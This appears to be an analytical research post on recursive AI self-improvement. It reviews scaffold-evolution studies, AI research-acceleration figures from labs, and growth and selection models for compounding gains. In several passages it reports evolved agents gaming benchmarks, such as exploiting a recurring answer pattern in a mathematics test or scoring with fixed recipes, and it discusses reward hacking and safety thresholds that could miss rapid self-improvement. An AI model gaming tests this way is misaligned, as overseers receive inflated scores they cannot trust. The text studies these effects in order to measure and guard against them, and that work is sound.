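
The three parts add up to the whole gain. An AI agent looked for the shortcuts, and a person checked its findings. They may have missed some, so the real improvement is at most the remainder.

Across the 21 combinations of method, model and benchmark with a statistically significant gain, on average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search had an option saying that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was always right, and all three search methods found this pattern. Testing on new questions did not expose the trick because those questions had the same flaw. One small model with an evolved scaffold correctly answered all 53 new questions that had this option, but only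 22 of the other 71.

Such a shortcut would also distort imp@k, a direct measure of self-modification skill. If the test tasks share the flaw, a modifier that finds the shortcut gets a high imp@k even though the solver is no better at mathematics.

Thirteen of the 21 combinations come from that mathematics test and from a simulated household, where scaffolds could score highly with fixed recipes. Five come from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where overfitting accounted for only about 5% of the gain on average and extra computing for about 6%. Some of the coding edits were clearly useful, such as a warning when a command has failed to change any file. But the searches used just 48 tasks, and two of the five evolved scaffolds did worse than the starting scaffold on new tasks, although Ding and colleagues had found no shortcuts in either.

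One of the shortcuts they found on SWE-bench could help with benchmark tasks but harm self-modification. The scaffold warned the model that its fix was too large if it added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful fixes in the search had been small. That advice is reasonable for most bug reports in a mature project, but the DGM's text-replacement command alone took about twenty lines, and the complete change, with its tests, was far longer. An agent that followed the advice while modifying itself would be less likely to write a new tool. The danger is hypothetical in this experiment, because a separate agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, made the modifications and did not use the scaffold it was improving.

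### Comparison with simply trying again

Any evolved scaffold can be checked against repeated attempts with the starting scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares five rounds of evolution with five attempts using the starting scaffold. The experiment ran three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two runs each. The first column of the table shows results when the agents had no unit tests to guide them. The second shows results with unit tests, counting a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

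| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests, any attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold adapted to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without unit tests, having the model choose the best of its five separate attempts scored 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for the evolved scaffold. The evolved scaffold did worse with all three models, most clearly with GPT-5.4, by 9.5 points. With tests, it also did worse than either way of making five attempts with the starting scaffold.

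This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a better scaffold: it can be reused on later tasks, while repeated attempts have to be made again for each task. But the scaffold has to work on those later tasks. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them on ten more, and tested them on the remaining 34. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a point or two.

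They also read the edits and concluded that most of them memorised fixes instead of capturing a general strategy. After one failure, the modifier wrote facts about a particular dataset into the prompt. After another, it recorded which version of a program to install. Their examples come from the method that adapts a scaffold to a single task, where memorising is to be expected. When one scaffold had to work for all the tasks, the modifiers wrote more general rules, such as copying fragile files before changing them or producing some output before time runs out. These rules were sensible, though capable models may already have learned most of them.

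The result may not apply to the DGM, which ran for 80 iterations and started with a weaker model and a clumsy file editor. This study used a strong model with a shell, so an evolved scaffold had fewer weaknesses to fix.

Changing the scaffold helped a great deal in long games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Wang and colleagues let agents change their scaffold during each game, with the same limit of 2,000 actions as agents whose scaffold stayed fixed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could also keep notes, and 77.5 when it could write tools and skills as well. It wrote about 11 tools per game and used them about 130 times, for example to compare two images of the board. An edit that fits only one game is useful here because the agent still has the rest of that game to play. The agents were also using coding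 skill to improve their own scaffolds, and their next score depended directly on the result.

### A lineage that cheated less

Selection by score does not always favour shortcuts. In the graphics-chip test by Srikanth and colleagues, the AIDE² agents became less likely to write programs that were fast only in isolation, although the search did not directly select for this. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅. Out of 38 cases, the count fell from 21 to 12 between the first and last of these agents, a drop of about two standard errors if the cases are independent.

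Grading on hidden data probably contributed to the fall, because an agent that optimizes for quirks of the visible score tends to lose. If the fall is real, the agents must have acquired a more general habit, since no task in the search involved graphics chips. A likely source is a sentence that AIDE₈₅ adds to every request for code, reminding the model that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. But nobody has tested which rewrites lowered the rate.

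AIDE₈₅ also contains a repair to one task's scoring script, which used to crash on every test case if a single one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed this flaw when it could have exploited it. The repair presumably also raised the agent's score, since one failed test case no longer made the agent fail the whole task. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the search would have kept an honest repair that lowered the score.

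## Coding skill and research skill in AI laboratories

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now use coding agents to help build their next models. The DGM's assumption matters here on a larger scale, because an agent that writes code well may not do AI research well. Unlike in scaffold rewriting, people choose the problems, assign tasks to the agents and decide which results to build on. The work also produces a model with new weights rather than a new scaffold, and that model replaces the old one as the researchers' assistant. A laboratory therefore gains more if, from one model to the next, better coding comes with better performance on the rest of the research.

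Programming is only part of that research. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post by OpenAI about its own researchers, sorts their use of agents into six phases taken from Epoch AI, a research group: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. These phases resemble the steps in changing an agent, but mistakes cost more. A large training run is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so researchers have to judge many ideas from small experiments.

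### Writing code and leading research at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures show that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code but leads only about a quarter of its research. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) that the code figure comes from an October securities filing and covers the company's code contributions. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

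The 26% figure comes from ratings by a Claude model, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "AI-led", the second-highest level, means that the AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. None of the work Anthropic measured reached full autonomy.

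The two figures measure different things. Suppose a researcher picks an experiment, has Claude write all the code, and then decides what the result means. All of that code counts as Claude's, but the work would probably count as collaboration, one level below "AI-led". If Anthropic had counted collaboration too, its research figure would also have been over 90%. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better Claude is at coding than at research. It suggests that people still lead much of the work for which Claude writes the code, either because Claude can't lead it or because Anthropic prefers not to let it.

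More code also doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this conclusion well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

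Amdahl's law shows how 45 and two can both be right. If coding takes up a share c of the work and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

If coding used to take half the time and became 45 times as fast, the work as a whole would go about 1.96 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. The one-half share is invented, and producing 45 times as much code is not the same as coding 45 times as fast. In a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the writer guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

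### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish alone

The figures OpenAI published in November, in a second *Research acceleration* (2026) post subtitled *The jagged frontier*, are closer to a success rate because they show how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

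These shares cover only the work that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed what they delegate, so part of the rise may not reflect better agents. In its September post, the company reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. That may be because agents plan badly or because researchers rarely ask them to plan.

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Since the lower figure is for a coding task, the agents were not simply worse at research than at programming. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task may differ in length and in what counts as success. An agent monitoring a healthy run may succeed just by raising no false alarm,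 while code that serves a model has to be correct and fast on particular hardware.

OpenAI's work on slow responses in ChatGPT is another case in which agents diagnosed problems better than they fixed them. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports that the company's agents investigated more than 1,700 slowdowns in just over three months and found the cause of over 600. They proposed fixes for about 400. About 50 of the fixes that engineers shipped matched or drew on an agent's suggestion, and about 15 used the agent's code unchanged. Engineers may have had reasons other than bad code for rewriting or shelving the rest. Still, writing the change was harder here than the DGM's division of labour between o1 and the parent might suggest.

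Agents also handle much shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the length of tasks that agents actually completed 80% of the time with estimates based on benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times the actual length at Google. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than benchmark tasks.

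### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

METR's benchmark results show uneven progress across kinds of research work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

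METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

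Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and on optimisation, where the aim is to make a number as high or low as possible. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

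The evaluation task is especially relevant to self-improvement because an AI system that did all of its own research would have to decide what to measure. In the DGM, HGM and AIDE², people supplied the tests and the agents only had to score well on them. An agent that can do this may not be good at writing useful tests.

### Choosing experiments while the coding stays fixed

Newer models code better and also do better on most other tests, so better research results could come from better code alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) removes that possibility by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements every experiment. This reverses the arrangement in the DGM, where o1 always proposed the change and the agent that implemented it varied.

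There are eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The Researcher gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip per attempt, and it can see how each submission scores on a validation set. For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same Coder and the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt on each task. They then measured how quickly a model reached a given score:

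compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours to reach the score / model's chip-hours to reach it

They compare how long the expert and the model take to reach the lower of their two final scores. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, reached 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since the Coder never changed, better implementation can't explain the rise. Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments has grown along with coding skill, at least when a fast, reliable score is available. A model that understands code well may also describe experiments more clearly, so keeping the Coder fixed doesn't remove every benefit of coding knowledge.

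The models' speed, measured by the compute multiplier, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final score relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The same weakness would hurt an agent that has to choose between two scaffolds whose scores differ by less than the noise.

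Jaffe and Sherburn also gave two models four of the tasks without the validation set or an explanation of how submissions would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The multipliers understate how well the models did relative to the experts, because the experts had the scores. Both models nearly always built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Even the ability to devise a substitute measure therefore seems to have improved between the two models.

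### Judging proposals that nobody has tested

Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance.

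Newer models showed no sign of improvement, though they should have done better if this skill improved along with coding skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it. A score slightly below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers bad proposals, because a model that guessed would score 45% or less about one time in six.

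TASTE and *TasteVal* measure different things, which may explain why newer models improved on only one of them. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TASTE compares a model's choices with experts' preferences, while *TasteVal* uses the results of experiments. A model could disagree with the experts and still pick the proposal that would have worked. The Researcher in *TasteVal* can also correct a bad choice after seeing its result, whereas a model in TASTE gets no feedback before it answers.

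Feedback may also explain why agents did well in another study of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. When researchers can measure a failure, an agent doesn't need to know in advance which method will work, because it can test many and keep the best.

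An invented example shows how far testing can make up for poor judgement. Suppose 30% of a person's ideas work and only 10% of an agent's do, and each idea succeeds or fails independently. The person has time to test three ideas, and the agent tests 20:

person: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

agent: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The agent is more likely than the person to find something that works, although each of its ideas is only a third as likely to succeed. If each could test only one idea, as with a very large training run, the person would succeed three times as often. An unreliable test would also hurt the agent more, because it picks from more ideas.

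### What follows coding skill

These results suggest that the parts of self-improvement most likely to improve along with coding are implementing a change, tracing a fault that leaves evidence in logs, and tuning a system against a quick and reliable score. A loop like AIDE², whose agents improve programs by trial and error, mostly needs these skills. Newer models have not shown the same progress in ranking untested ideas, and the best of them still can't design evaluations that METR's researchers find useful. None of these studies tested how well a model chooses problems worth solving.

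Coding and experiment-tuning may improve together because similar training suits both, rather than because better coding improves experiment-tuning. Laboratories improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. If similar training explains the pattern, a laboratory that found a good way to reward research judgement could improve it without improving coding, and one that trained only on harder programming tasks might see little change in how well its models choose what to study.

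## How gains accumulate when the two skills are linked and when they are not

If better coding makes an agent even slightly better at modifying agents, the effect can build up over many generations. A small growth model shows how. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Let S be an agent's coding skill and M its self-modification skill:

new S = S + kM

M = M₀ + c(S − S₀)

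S₀ and M₀ are the starting values of S and M. The constant k is how much coding skill one generation gains per unit of M, and the coupling c is how much M rises when S rises by one unit.

One generation adds kM to S, which adds c × kM to M. The next generation therefore gains:

k × (M + ckM) = (1 + ck) × kM

Each gain is 1 + ck times the previous one. Gains grow if c is positive, stay constant if c is zero, and shrink if c is negative. c could be negative if, for example, the edits that raise the score also make the agent's code longer and harder to change safely. The table shows ten generations, starting with a gain of 2 units.

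| ck | Gain in generation 1 | Gain in generation 10 | Total after 3 generations | Total after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 13.0 |

It is hard to tell from the first few generations whether the skills are coupled. After three generations, the totals differ by little more than one unit. If a unit is one percentage point on a benchmark, this difference is far smaller than the standard error of a score on 200 tasks, which is about 3.5 points. After ten generations, the total with positive coupling is 12 points higher than the total with no coupling, which is about 2.4 standard errors of the difference between two such scores. A search also needs more than ten iterations to reach ten generations, because many of its agents are siblings.

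The unit of S also matters. METR's time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If S counts doublings, it rises by the same amount each month, as it would with no coupling, even though the time horizon in hours grows exponentially. Exponential growth is therefore not by itself a sign that better agents are speeding up their own improvement.

### When each step gets harder

Easy improvements tend to come first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research effort. To add this to the growth model, suppose that k falls by a factor of d each generation, so the same modifier gains only 1/d as much as before. Then:

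next gain / present gain = (1 + ck) / d

Gains now grow only if 1 + ck is greater than d. With ck = 0.1, the next gain is 4.8% larger than the last if d is 1.05, and 4.3% smaller if d is 1.15.

Because k keeps falling, ck falls too, and the condition gets harder to meet. If ck starts at 0.1 and d is 1.05, gains grow until the sixteenth generation and then shrink. The first ten generations add 23.6 units, compared with 16.2 without coupling at the same difficulty. Coupling can thus add a lot to the total gain even if it never leads to runaway growth.

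Small gains also take more testing to confirm. The error of a score shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, lists rising validation costs among the reasons a few generations of better modifiers need not lead to sustained acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition for AI research as a whole:

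R = χa / σ

Here, a measures how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. In the growth model, ck corresponds to χa and d − 1 to σ. In the example with d = 1.05, R therefore starts at 2 and falls below 1 after about 15 generations.

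In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up progress but leave R unchanged. Weak feedback can still bring large gains. In one scenario where R stays below 1 throughout, feedback cuts the time to an illustrative threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. These times follow from assumed parameters and are not forecasts.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Halving the computing used by the second process cuts the total from 100 units to 75, and halving it again cuts the total to 62.5. The total can never fall below 50, so these improvements can at most double overall efficiency. If agents get better at writing code but not at choosing research questions, progress could speed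 up and then stall in the same way.

### What weak correlation does to selection

The growth model follows a single line of agents, but a search such as the DGM also chooses among many. If better coders tend to be better modifiers, choosing agents by coding score also raises their average self-modification skill. Plant and animal breeders have formulas for this kind of gain because they often select on one trait to improve another. For example, *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* (2016) calculates how selecting apples by instrument readings would change their sweetness, hardness and tartness as judged by tasters.

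The basic rule is the breeder's equation, which Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, also gives in this form:

response = intensity × accuracy × spread

The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the value that offspring inherit, and spread is the standard deviation of that value. Intensity depends on the share of candidates the breeder keeps. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and the breeder keeps the top 20%, those candidates average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the intensity is 1.4.

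For agents, suppose that benchmark scores and self-modification skill are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If a search keeps the top 20% by score, then among the agents it keeps:

rise in average self-modification skill = 1.4 × ρ standard deviations

With a correlation of 0.3, the rise is 0.42 standard deviations. Keeping only the top 1% would increase the intensity to 2.67 and the rise to 0.80. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 while still keeping the top 20% would raise it slightly more, to 0.84, without testing 100 agents for each one kept. The benefit also depends on how widely the agents differ. If they are almost equally good modifiers, 0.42 standard deviations is a very small improvement.

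Better parents do not guarantee better offspring. Walsh (2021), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives a formula for the correlated response, which is how much the offspring's second trait changes when the breeder selects on the first:

correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the intensity of selection, h₁² and h₂² are the shares of the variation in each trait that offspring can inherit, r is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the second trait. If r is zero, the selected parents may be better than average at the second trait, but their offspring are not.

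A child agent starts with a copy of its parent's code but does not inherit the parent's luck on the tests. If half of the variation in scores is luck, h₁ is about 0.71. With r = 0.3 and h₂ = 1, the response then falls from 0.42 to 0.30 standard deviations, not counting any effect of the new edit.

Selecting too strictly can also limit later gains. Agents with a single parent resemble clones, and Walsh notes that selecting the best clones produces a larger immediate gain than crossing selected parents but leaves much less variation for later generations. This supports the DGM's practice of keeping weaker agents in its archive.

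### Scores can rise while self-modification stands still

A rising curve does not show that gains are compounding. In AIDE²'s main run, the best grade kept rising even though one fixed agent wrote every revision. The growth model also adds 2 units in every generation when c is zero.

Even accelerating gains do not show that the two skills are linked. Suppose the skills are not linked and a laboratory's agents gain 2 units per generation, but the laboratory keeps buying computers and gets through one generation in the first month, two in the second and four in the third. The monthly gains are 2, 4 and 8 units, although no agent is better at modifying agents than the first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) avoids this confusion by measuring work instead of time. By its definition, gain is recursive if a system helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size,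 or that improves more on the same resources. This laboratory therefore has no recursive gain.

A forecast that assumes coding gains speed up later progress can therefore be much too high. In the growth model, assuming ck is 0.1 when it is zero overstates ten generations of progress by about 60%.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how much AI progress speeds up AI research. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9%, and they see evidence that it is increasing. The estimate relies on reports of how much more work AI engineers get done with these agents, so the true figure is lower if agents speed up engineering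 more than the rest of research.

A safety threshold based on coding scores could also raise false alarms. Suppose a developer's policy requires tighter security once a model reaches a certain coding score, because the model might then start to improve itself rapidly. A model could reach that score just by getting better at fixing bugs. The precautions might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the model's skill at hacking, but the score would not show that rapid self-improvement was near.

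### Self-modification can improve while scores stay flat

Wang and colleagues point out that a search might first get better at self-improvement and turn to benchmark tasks only later. Suppose a loop spends five generations on its modifier, raising M by 20% each time and leaving coding skill, and so its score, unchanged. It then spends five generations improving the solver, and each one adds 2 × 1.2⁵, or about 5 units. In the ninth generation, its score overtakes that of a loop that gains a steady 2 units per generation. It finishes 24.9 units above the start, compared with 20 for the steady loop.

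A forecaster who saw only the first five generations would expect no progress. Burtsev describes a milder version of this problem, in which amplification just after R rises above 1 may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

To notice such a change early, researchers would have to measure the modifiers directly, for example by testing imp@k at regular intervals with the same starting agent. For whole laboratories, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish figures on how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and how much their models contribute to research, such as the share of technical advances AI produces.

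This is the more dangerous case for a safety threshold, because a coding score would not serve as a warning. If the two skills are jointly normal, a policy that covers the top 20% of models by coding score would cover 20% of the models in the top 20% for self-modification when the skills are uncorrelated, about 33% when the correlation is 0.3, and still only about 60% when it is 0.75.

Assessing a single model against a threshold can also miss changes in the organisation around it. If faster review raised χ, the fraction of gains that survives, from 0.5 to 0.75, R would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 without any change to the model. Burtsev also shows that laboratories can amplify one another's improvements even if R is below 1 in each. For example, if three laboratories each have an R of 0.6 and each adds 0.3 to both of the others, the combined figure is 1.2.

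### Designing a loop when the link is uncertain

Designers who doubt that coding scores identify good modifiers can change how the search picks parents, who modifies them, or what the tests measure. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improvement methods similarly, by who writes a change, how new versions build on earlier ones, and what feedback is used to decide which changes to keep. The table compares five designs, and a loop can combine several of them.

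| Design | Most useful when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Select parents by their descendants | Scores predict later progress poorly | Waiting for evidence |
| Let agents edit the modifier | The first modifier is poor | Harmful edits can spread |
| Promote an agent to modifier only after a direct test | A bad modifier would do lasting damage | Many complete runs |
| Keep the modifier fixed and improve the solver | Coupling is weak or the run is short | No compounding |
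| Change the tasks along with the agents | Agents exhaust or exploit fixed tasks | Scores lose their common scale |

Breeders face the same problem as a search that selects by descendants. An animal's offspring reveal more about its heritable value than its own measurements do, but they take time to appear. For agents, which have one parent, the breeder's equation per unit of time becomes:

rate of response = intensity × accuracy × spread / generation time

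If judging agents by their descendants doubles the time per generation, it must be more than twice as accurate as judging them by their own scores to produce faster gains. HGM avoids much of this delay because its search tests descendants anyway. HGM's estimates also predicted later descendants' scores better than agents' own scores did, although the comparison favoured HGM. But a high estimate could reflect an agent's skill at making modifications or the good code its descendants inherited.

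A designer could add a third agent to improve a fixed modifier, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, that agent would then be the fixed part, and so would any fourth agent added to improve it. A program that can edit its own modifier avoids this infinite regress. In the growth model, M can then rise through edits that leave S unchanged, so progress depends less on c.

In the hyperagent experiments, this helped most when the first modifier was very poor, and it gave no visible advantage over the DGM on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues kept the tests and the method of choosing parents fixed, partly for safety. They say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

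Srikanth and colleagues propose the strictest rule, that an agent should take over the outer loop only if it runs the loop more effectively than the agent that produced it. This prevents a good solver from becoming a bad modifier, but the test needs many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about:

16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

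The ignition test had three runs per side. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 16 runs per side, and detecting a difference of 0.005 takes about 64.

Testing less often would reduce the number of runs the rule requires. In the growth model with k = 1, M₀ = 2 and c = 0.1, if the first modifier stays in charge, the newest agent has an M of 2.2 after one generation and 4 after ten, compared with the modifier's 2. The difference is ten times as large after ten generations, so the test would need only about a hundredth as many runs. However, the loop would lose some compounding between tests.

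For a short project, a fixed modifier may be the best choice. Over three generations, coupling of ck = 0.1 adds only 0.6 units, which may not justify the effort of testing new modifiers or the risk of adopting a bad one. Reviewers also have only one modifier to check. A cheap model may be enough if the job is simple, since Lin and colleagues found no clear difference among seven models that wrote instructions for other agents. Developers can still swap in a stronger model when one comes out, which raises M from outside the loop. But a fixed modifier may struggle as the agents it edits become more complex, as happened in the second half of the DGM's SWE-bench experiment.

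The first four designs do not change the tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that fixed criteria expose a search to saturated benchmarks, biased judges and reward hacking, in which agents raise their scores without doing the task better. Its search therefore improves the evaluators as well as the agents. A new evaluator replaces an old one only after passing a check against ground truth that does not depend on any evaluator.

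Schaul (2024) explains why such a check matters in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. Nothing inside a closed system corrects the feedback used to correct an agent's behaviour, so agents may come to exploit a badly designed score. Schaul suggests using many narrow tasks, each with a reliable score, instead of one universal test. A separate judge would then decide which tasks to keep, possibly after seeing what agents learn from them.

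New tasks could also make the score a better measure of self-modification skill. An agent might have to diagnose another agent's failures, or choose between two scaffolds whose test results are noisy. If such tasks raised the correlation between the score and this skill from 0.3 to 0.6, selecting the top 20% of agents by score would raise average self-modification skill twice as much. But changing the tasks would mean that scores from different periods were no longer comparable, so developers would also need a fixed set of tasks that the search never uses to check whether later agents are better.
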